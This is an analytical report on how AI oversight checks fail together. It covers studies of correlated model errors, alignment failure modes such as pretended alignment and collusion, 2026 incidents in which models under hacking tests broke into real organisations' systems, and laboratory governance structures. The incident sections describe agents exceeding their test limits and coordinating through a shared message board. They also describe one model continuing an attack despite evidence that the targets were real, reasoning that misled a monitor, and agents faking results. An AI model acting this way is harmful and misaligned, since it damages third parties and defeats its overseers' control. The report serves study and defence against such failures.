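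To study how shared mistakes affect oversight, Goel and colleagues designed a measure of how similarly two models err (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, not just the answer it chooses.

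Goel and colleagues then used models to judge other models' answers. In one set of comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 27B graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In a different experiment, the researchers trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models gained more when the two started with different knowledge. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

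*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

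This matters for Joseph's point about disagreement, because comparing two models' answers exposes a mistake if they are wrong in different ways, but not if they choose the same wrong answer. Buying the second model from another company helps less than a buyer might expect, particularly if both models are among the best available. A plausible common cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, although neither study isolates it.

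The evidence that models' mistakes are becoming more similar has limits. As models improve, their remaining errors come increasingly from the hardest questions, and some come from questions whose official answer is wrong. When two models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong official answer, they are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often as models get better. Most leaderboard questions are also unlike the work of an overseer, who may have to notice that something is missing from a long report. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The finding that judges favour models like themselves is more relevant to oversight, because it comes from models that were acting as reviewers.

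### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

The studies of model errors compare the answers of finished systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead ask whether the techniques developers use to make AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their approach to safety as defence in depth, and that the value of this approach depends on whether the techniques would fail together.

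Three of the seven techniques fit easily into the way companies already train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does most of the rating, following written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

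The others depart further from ordinary practice. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker models and then trains a stronger model on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

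Dung and Mai consider whether each technique would be vulnerable to seven conditions they call failure modes. One is a high "safety tax", meaning that the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers won't use it. Another arises when judging work is not much easier than doing it, which undermines any technique that relies on ratings. A third is that a model behaves well on its training examples but generalises from them in a dangerous way. The remaining four are sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, models that collude with each other, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

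Dung and Mai find that the three techniques that are cheapest to adopt share almost all their failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six, and RLHF has five of those six. The exception is collusion between models, which they rule out for RLHF because its ratings come directly from people. If a developer layers all three techniques, most of the conditions that would defeat one could also defeat the others.

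The paper's summary table is inconsistent with its text on some of the other techniques. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both, and a later passage again implies that pretence is a problem for it. The table marks jumps in capability as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text calls them a failure mode. The discussion implies that representation engineering is safe from dangerous generalisation, but the table and the main analysis both say it is not.

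| Technique | Failure modes in the paper's table | Failure modes in its main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 | 5 |
| RLAIF | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 6 | 6 |
| Debate | 5, and 1 unclear | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Scientist AI | 1, and 2 unclear | 2, and 1 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 4 |

The discrepancies weaken one of the recommendations but do not affect the finding about the cheap techniques. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. In the main analysis, however, iterated amplification has twice as many failure modes as representation engineering, which is also much cheaper. Their other suggestion, to combine debate with representation engineering, is better supported because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation is the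 only failure mode clearly listed for both in the table.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. They reasoned about each technique from published work and ran no experiments. They also left out other protections, such as monitoring and safety testing. Counting failure modes gives each one equal weight, but two techniques that share one very likely condition may fail together more often than two that share four unlikely ones. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the table lists some of the hard cases but not how often they occur or how often each technique fails on them. It is most useful as a list of places to look for a common cause, like the nuclear assessor's list of mechanisms that appear under several levels of defence.

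### One model in several oversight roles

A laboratory may have several oversight functions, meaning people, teams or outside bodies whose job is to check or stop what its developers do. Suppose three of them have separate managers and budgets but use the same AI model as a reviewer. If the model misjudges a certain kind of case, all three may approve it.

In the worst case, the functions show the model the same material with similar instructions, and it gives the same verdict every time. If it misses 5.9% of flawed work, three reviews together also miss 5.9%. Three separate reviewers who merely found the same cases hard would together miss about 1.3%. Most real arrangements will do somewhat better than the worst case, because one function may give the model a piece of code and another a record of what the code did. Giving the reviewers different evidence probably helps more than rewording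 their instructions.

The problem is worse still when a model reviews its own work or that of a closely related model. The error that led to a faulty answer may also make the answer look correct on review. Goel and colleagues' results on judges suggest that the same problem can occur, to a lesser degree, when models from different companies make similar mistakes.

When every function uses the same model, one update also changes every check at once. If a new version is worse at spotting a certain kind of fault, all the functions get worse at spotting it on the same day. A laboratory could move one function to the new version first and compare its verdicts with the others' for a while. The advantage of a single model is that a correction also reaches every function at once, but someone has to discover the fault first.

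A laboratory can measure the overlap by giving two reviewers 1,000 pieces of work with known flaws and recording what each one misses. If each misses 59 and their errors are independent, we would expect them to share three or four misses. If they share 25, they behave like the pair in the earlier example that found the same cases hard. With only 100 items, the expected overlaps would be about 0.3 and 2.5, too close for one trial to distinguish reliably. The laboratory can also use the test to choose a second reviewer by how many of the first one's misses it catches, which is more informative than its overall score.

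Such a test will be too optimistic if the people who invent the flaws share the reviewers' blind spots. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions by Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Extremely rare failures pose a more basic problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software requires.

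For these reasons, the best test items are real mistakes that earlier reviews approved and that were discovered some other way, such as through a customer's complaint or a failure in use. A laboratory will have few of them at first, but each is known to be hard for its own reviewers.

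## The AI test incidents of 2026: shared contractors and shared assumptions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. The tests told the models to attack practice targets, and the models should have had no way to reach anyone else. Laboratories run such tests to find out how well a new model can hack, and they turn off some of its usual safeguards so that the results show its full ability. Outsiders then depend for protection mainly on the test environment and on the people and software that watch it. The incidents are useful evidence about those checks because, in each case, all of them missed a real fault or let it pass.

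### One contractor for several laboratories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that all three involved the environment of a partner, the testing company Irregular. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access when in fact it had. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about the open connection. In a later assessment, it added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test that Irregular had also built.

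On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own incident at Irregular, in which models in a test were also wrongly told they were offline. Meta confirmed another case that week. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Irregular's spokesperson called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether it had affected other clients. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer.

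Irregular's main defence was that nothing sophisticated had happened. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes its statement that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a properly sealed environment. Irregular later published findings from its own investigation. It blamed "human oversight" for the fictional target in one test having the same name as a real website. It also said that existing monitoring tools were poorly suited to the logs of hacking tests, and that there was too much traffic to review by hand.

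The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised the findings. Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It argued that the public cases came "from a single evaluation scenario" and so were not materially separate, but Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. If Anthropic is right, the fault was in the environment the scenarios shared and could have affected any client who used that environment.

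The first known incident dates from January, but Anthropic began reviewing old test records only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach. By the next day it had identified the first three incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

### What a shared supplier does to the odds

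Suppose four laboratories pay contractors to test their models, and each contractor has a 5% annual chance of leaving a connection open. The table compares separate contractors, whose mistakes are statistically independent, with one shared contractor.

| Arrangement | Laboratories affected, on average | At least one affected | All four affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate contractors | 0.2 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
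| One shared contractor | 0.2 | 5% | 5% |
| One shared contractor, half as likely to make the mistake | 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Each laboratory faces a 5% risk in both of the first two rows, so a laboratory that considers only its own risk has no reason to care how many rivals use its contractor. It may even prefer a popular contractor, because a specialist with many clients could make fewer mistakes, as in the bottom row.

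The disadvantage is greater for anyone who treats the laboratories as separate sources of evidence, such as a government that wants to know whether the industry tests its models safely. Four good safety records are much weaker evidence if all four laboratories relied on one company's environment. A shared contractor is therefore a common cause across the industry, just as one spreadsheet can be across a bank's three lines.

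A shared contractor also has more clients who might notice a fault. If the four laboratories check independently and each has a 20% chance of finding an open connection in a given month, there is a 59% chance that at least one will find it. But a client who has hired specialists in secure testing has a reason not to check their work, and may assume that other clients have done so. This is the social shirking that Scott Sagan described among guards, except that the people shirking may work for rival companies and never speak to each other.

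So many laboratories came to use Irregular partly because few organisations do this work. In March 2025, Irregular wrote on its site that its testing platform was already helping "multiple top frontier labs". ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that investors valued the company at $450 million that September.

Other evaluators also work with several laboratories. METR, an independent research organisation that tests models from many developers, has also had security problems. In March 2026, for example, a flaw in an app that a researcher was running let someone steal a key to METR's account for publicly available models (METR, 2026). METR does not believe the attackers obtained sensitive data in its recent incidents, but says some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle.

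### Checks that accepted the same false statement

Anthropic listed several checks that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Most of the other barriers needed for defence in depth were missing or weak, so they did not fail together in the way that three working lines might.

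The belief that the environment was sealed helps explain why monitoring was weak, since people have little reason to watch a connection they think does not exist. In April, Anthropic had started a large security programme, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new features. It later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Someone in the programme would have needed to question whether the contractor's environment was sealed, and apparently nobody did.

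The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did not hold that belief in a hacking evaluation that began on 25 July, because it had deliberately given the models internet access. Some models went beyond the limits of the test. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. AISI's own practice was flawed, since it had not told the models clearly how they could use the internet. Still, it found its problem in three days, while the earliest incident at Irregular went undetected for months.

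The false statement also reached the models, whose safety training, which Anthropic had left in place, was one of the few remaining protections. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. When it later reran parts of the tests with stronger clues that the systems were real, one model, Mythos 5, still mostly continued. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. The false statement therefore explains less of their behaviour than it first seemed to.

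A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or recklessness. The software would have caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. JPMorgan's reviewers had a similar problem when they started from the traders' own prices. Monitors that block actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

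### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This breach prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, in its own environment, and Irregular was not involved. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day.

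| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
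| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
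| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and went public the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had contained the attack and published a disclosure five days before OpenAI named its models. But Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI had noticed trouble in its own systems more than six weeks before the intrusion, but did not connect it to the intrusion until a week after the intrusion ended.

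OpenAI therefore failed mostly in how it responded, as Commonwealth Bank had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The team that noticed the problem in May, the responders of 27 June and the leaders who handled the July incident each had part of the information. The June responders had identified the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in July were unaware of it. Lawyers and personnel staff at Wells Fargo had also seen individual cases without combining them.

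A shared assumption may have made each warning look less serious. Staff expect strange activity during a hacking test, so tracing an alert to such a test can seem to explain it, even though the activity may no longer be inside the test. Anthropic reached a related conclusion about its own incidents, that an environment with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

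OpenAI had also turned off the software that normally blocks dangerous requests, because it would have interfered with measuring the models' abilities. At the time, its monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying what the monitors needed to find.

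### One service behind two kinds of isolation

OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most tests, away from each other. Both kinds of isolation depended on the same internal service, which supplied software packages to the test environments. The safety systems at Browns Ferry had a similar weakness because their cables ran through a shared area.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, but they left the test environments dependent on it. Agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI removed the service from these environments only after the breach.

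Communication between the agents also made the remaining barriers less useful. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Suppose, as an illustration, there are three barriers, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past any one of them. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that one of them gets past all three is about one in a million. If they share every discovery, once one agent finds a way past a barrier, all of them can use it. The chance that at least one agent finds a way past a given barrier is about 70%, and the chance that the agents get past all three is about 34%.

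The barriers in this example have no common cause of failure and are equally strong in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the agents' ability to use each other's work. An engineer who tested the barriers against one agent at a time would be far too optimistic, even if she were right that the barriers were statistically independent.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

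Their report helps confirm what the agents did, but it differs from OpenAI's on why they did it. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would be scored. One benefit of a second opinion is that it can reveal such disagreements, even when both groups have access to much of the same evidence.

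The report says much less about why OpenAI's staff did not act on the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the agent records came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outsiders again affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

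METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

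Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will run for at least eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, containing the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Claude carried out the second stage of that search and may share some blind spots with the models whose work it was reviewing. METR has also become an investigator for two rival laboratories, so its own blind spots could affect what outsiders learn about both.

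### What the laboratories changed

Some of the changes removed a condition that had weakened several checks at once, while others added another check.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed the common software service from its research environments | Removes a shared dependency |
| OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | Reverses the presumption that a test may continue |
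| OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning | Adds a check that false reasoning might mislead |
| Anthropic asks testing partners to verify the environment before every evaluation | Replaces a shared belief with a check |
| Anthropic asks partners to write limits as instructions, not as descriptions | Removes a possible false statement from the test |
| Anthropic's new software blocks suspicious actions in real time | Adds a check that still works if the environment is open |

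Changing the wording of tests takes almost no effort. The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, and everyone who relies on it then makes the same mistake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains valid however the environment is configured. A model may disobey it, but a monitor or a human reviewer can see the violation without first deciding whether the environment was real.

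OpenAI's 30-minute rule most directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June. If it had applied then, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue instead of a reason to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause an activity and which teams must take part in the response. These changes may do more than extra monitoring, which is useful only if people take the alerts seriously. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long.

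Both laboratories said they looked forward to working with Irregular further, so they still share a supplier. Anthropic's new rules should make this less dangerous, because they require a partner to check that an environment is sealed before using it. The rules would protect Anthropic better if its own staff, or another contractor, repeated some of the checks.

The industry may also be creating a new common cause of failure through shared testing standards. Irregular is writing a white paper on secure testing, OpenAI plans to take part in it, and Anthropic has sent its own list of practices to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Common standards would have helped in these cases, since a simple connection test before each evaluation should have revealed the fault. But, like a bank's common list of risks, they could lead everyone to miss the same danger.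 An evaluator could guard against this by following the standards and then running some tests of its own design.

### Ordinary mistakes or shared weaknesses?

Irregular's account suggests a simpler explanation, that someone left a connection open and nobody checked. Anthropic initially described its incidents similarly, as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure to give the models good aims. It has since put more blame on the models but still believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. The three incidents it first reported involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed.

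This explanation fits OpenAI less well, where agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and staff had several warnings. ComplexDiscovery sensibly cautions against treating the two kinds of incident as one. Better configuration also may not be enough. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

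An open connection at a shared contractor can be both an ordinary mistake and a common cause. The more important disagreement is about whether the laboratories' checks would catch the next fault. If these were isolated mistakes, closing the connection leaves the laboratories with several working checks, but if the checks shared a deeper weakness, a different fault could get past them too.

Planting harmless faults would be the best way to find out. A laboratory could occasionally open a connection to a decoy computer during a test, without telling the evaluators or the staff who monitor them, and record which checks detected it. If each check missed different faults, the simpler explanation would be more plausible. If the checks mostly missed the same faults, closing a single connection would have solved very little.

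Irregular could also publish how many test runs had an open connection, which clients they belonged to and whether any client had tested the environment first. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, but that rate may be misleadingly low because most of the others may have been properly sealed. If only 100 runs had an open connection, an alarming 6% of them would have been harmful.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. But the results still suggest that the models' own restraint is not yet a dependable barrier if another mistake occurs.

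Disclosures have continued. In October, Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such incidents, quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. This is a reason to doubt that the problem was confined to one contractor's settings, but to judge whether the same weakness was responsible, we would need to know who was supervising the agents and what those supervisors assumed.

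In OpenAI's case, the most useful evidence would come from the people on call on 27 June. If they thought the activity was dangerous but lacked the authority to stop the evaluation, clearer rules about who can stop one should solve much of the problem. If they had the authority but let the evaluation continue because hacking seemed normal in a hacking test, other teams may well make the same judgement about the next alert.

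## Stacking oversight functions at AI laboratories

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of cybersecurity practitioners, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Anthropic has also been adding reviewers. Whether a new function catches dangers that the others miss depends largely on where it gets its information and what it can do with a bad result.

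### Three lines in an AI company

Schuett proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt the three lines model. The first line would be the people who build AI systems. A research lead would answer for the risks of one project, and responsibility would pass upwards to a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against dividing responsibility between several executives, because that can dilute it.

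The risk management, legal and compliance teams would form the second line, and internal audit would form the third. The auditors could examine a model, its effects or the company's governance, or hire outsiders to test a system for weaknesses by attacking it. Most large technology companies already have internal auditors, though they often neglect AI's risks to society. Smaller laboratories would have to create an internal audit function.

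Schuett would generally keep technical safety, ethics and policy teams out of the second line, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers understand the models far better than a compliance officer does, but they often share the developers' training and assumptions, which is another reason for caution. Banks face the same choice when they decide how close to the traders their risk managers should sit.

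Schuett expects the three lines model to help by exposing risks that each team thinks another is managing, and by showing the board which controls look adequate but fail in practice. He concedes that this rests more on plausibility than on evidence. For catastrophic risks, he would rather a company duplicate work than leave a risk uncovered, though a duplicate check may repeat the first one's mistakes.

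### The case for internal auditors

A year later, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made a fuller case for the third line. Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and a head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in 2023, where some directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information. They dismissed him and then had to resign themselves. Schuett adds that many details are not public and that nobody can say whether auditors would have changed the outcome.

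Developers often test their own models during training. They have strong reasons to play down worrying results because they want to release quickly, and they may skip some tests altogether. Schuett suggests that auditors question how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and check whether staff follow the purpose of the safety framework or only its formal requirements. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers and take them to the board.

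Schuett sees three main limits to internal audit. First, it slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Second, the success of an audit depends on individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Third, senior managers can capture auditors by influencing them informally, even though the auditors formally answer to the board. A captured audit function tends to fail when management fails, which is when the board most needs it.

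Schuett recommends external auditors, independent red teams (groups that attack a system to test it) and ethics boards to complement the three lines. He also wants all these groups to use the same risk categories, threat models and thresholds, and to submit joint reports where appropriate. Like the Institute of Internal Auditors' push for coordination, this would close gaps but could also give every group the same blind spots.

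### How to build the function

Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described what such auditors could do. They could test a model and its safeguards directly. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Or they could review governance, meaning who makes decisions and on what information.

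Governance reviews are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but the reviews can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

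Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. In-house auditors know the company and can review secret material without taking it elsewhere, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. A laboratory that moves its safety staff into audit also needs a waiting period, because they might otherwise review controls they designed. Outside firms look more independent but know less about the company, and some also sell it consulting or software.

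What auditors can examine matters as much as who employs them. With policies and organisation charts alone, they can check only what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show what staff do, and logs and test results show whether the technical controls work. METR, the independent evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. METR could still find weak arguments, but it would have had trouble detecting a false answer from Anthropic.

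Auditors must also decide how often to return. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. If a safeguard stops working at a random time, an annual audit will find the fault about six months later on average, after one or two more major models have come out. A quarterly audit would find it in about six weeks. But the same staff would have to answer auditors' questions four times a year, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve frequent audits for the riskiest areas and automate some of the monitoring. They also suggest rapid reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident.

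### Who decides a release

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, reads reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can accept or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. The committee can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved.

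OpenAI may also ask outsiders to test a model or advise the group, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, does not require it to.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then send the report, their decision and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the directors.

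The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic promises an external review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one, a power it gave the trust in April 2026. It also promises a review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The reviewers see an almost complete report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop anything, and the board may receive the report before they finish.

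Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good, so it resembles the savings deposit audit, which confirmed only that the validation had taken place.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with the company's ethics principles when Schuett described it, and it is unclear from his account who approves a release. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has internal auditors, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have at the time.

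The table compares the main functions at OpenAI and Anthropic with the audit function that Gomez and colleagues recommend. "Unspecified" means the company's published framework does not settle the point.

| Function | Who pays | Source of information | Where its people come from | Tools and methods | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Company reports on capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's senior staff | Company tests, sometimes outside tests | Recommends |
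| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Unspecified | Unspecified | The board | Oversight of leaders' decisions | Can delay |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Risk Report and colleagues' criticisms | Anthropic | Company tests, some outside tests | Decide |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Unspecified | The same report and criticisms, with briefings for the trust | Directors and trustees | The trust can request an outside review | Must approve if the case depends on competitors |
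| Anthropic's external reviewers | Unspecified | Almost complete Risk Report and answers to questions | Outside organisations with no financial stake | Expert criticism of the company's evidence | None, but can publish |
| Internal audit, as proposed | The company | Its own access to staff and records | Employees and outside specialists | Tests of models, systems and governance | Reports to the board |

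### One release through the stack

Suppose a laboratory builds a model that is very good at hacking but performs badly whenever it recognises a test. The developers test it and rate the danger as moderate.

At OpenAI, the advisory group would read that rating, the leaders would read the group's advice, and the board committee would oversee the leaders. Unless someone ordered a different test, all three would rely on the same mistaken result. OpenAI has some protection against this because it treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule that out. But the people who decide how much margin to add would also start from the mistaken rating.

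At Anthropic, the rating would go into the Risk Report, which at least 200 employees read in full. Employees could challenge the rating, and the board and trust would see their criticisms, which is better than seeing only a conclusion. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. A sceptical engineer therefore has several ways to reach someone senior, but she would still need evidence that the test result was wrong, most likely from another test.

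Money is a second shared condition. Everyone in the internal functions works for the laboratory, and anyone who holds its shares gains if a successful release raises their value. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but has no such rule for the two executives who make the decision. A trustee without shares would not face this pressure but would still be reading a report by people who may own some.

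The functions may also rely on the same AI tools. Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for misconduct by people or models. It acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. If so, the developers, executives and external reviewers could all be reading evidence that a model had shaped.

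Finally, the whole company knows what its rivals are doing. If a competitor is about to release something similar, the developers may cut a test short, the advisers may accept a smaller safety margin and the board may hesitate to delay, even if no one has told them to.

### Competition and the pledge to pause

According to Schuett, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all once had safety frameworks that committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Two of them have since given more weight to what their competitors do. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that its revised framework left open the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

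In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risks at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It still commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also commits to delay if there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the danger and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

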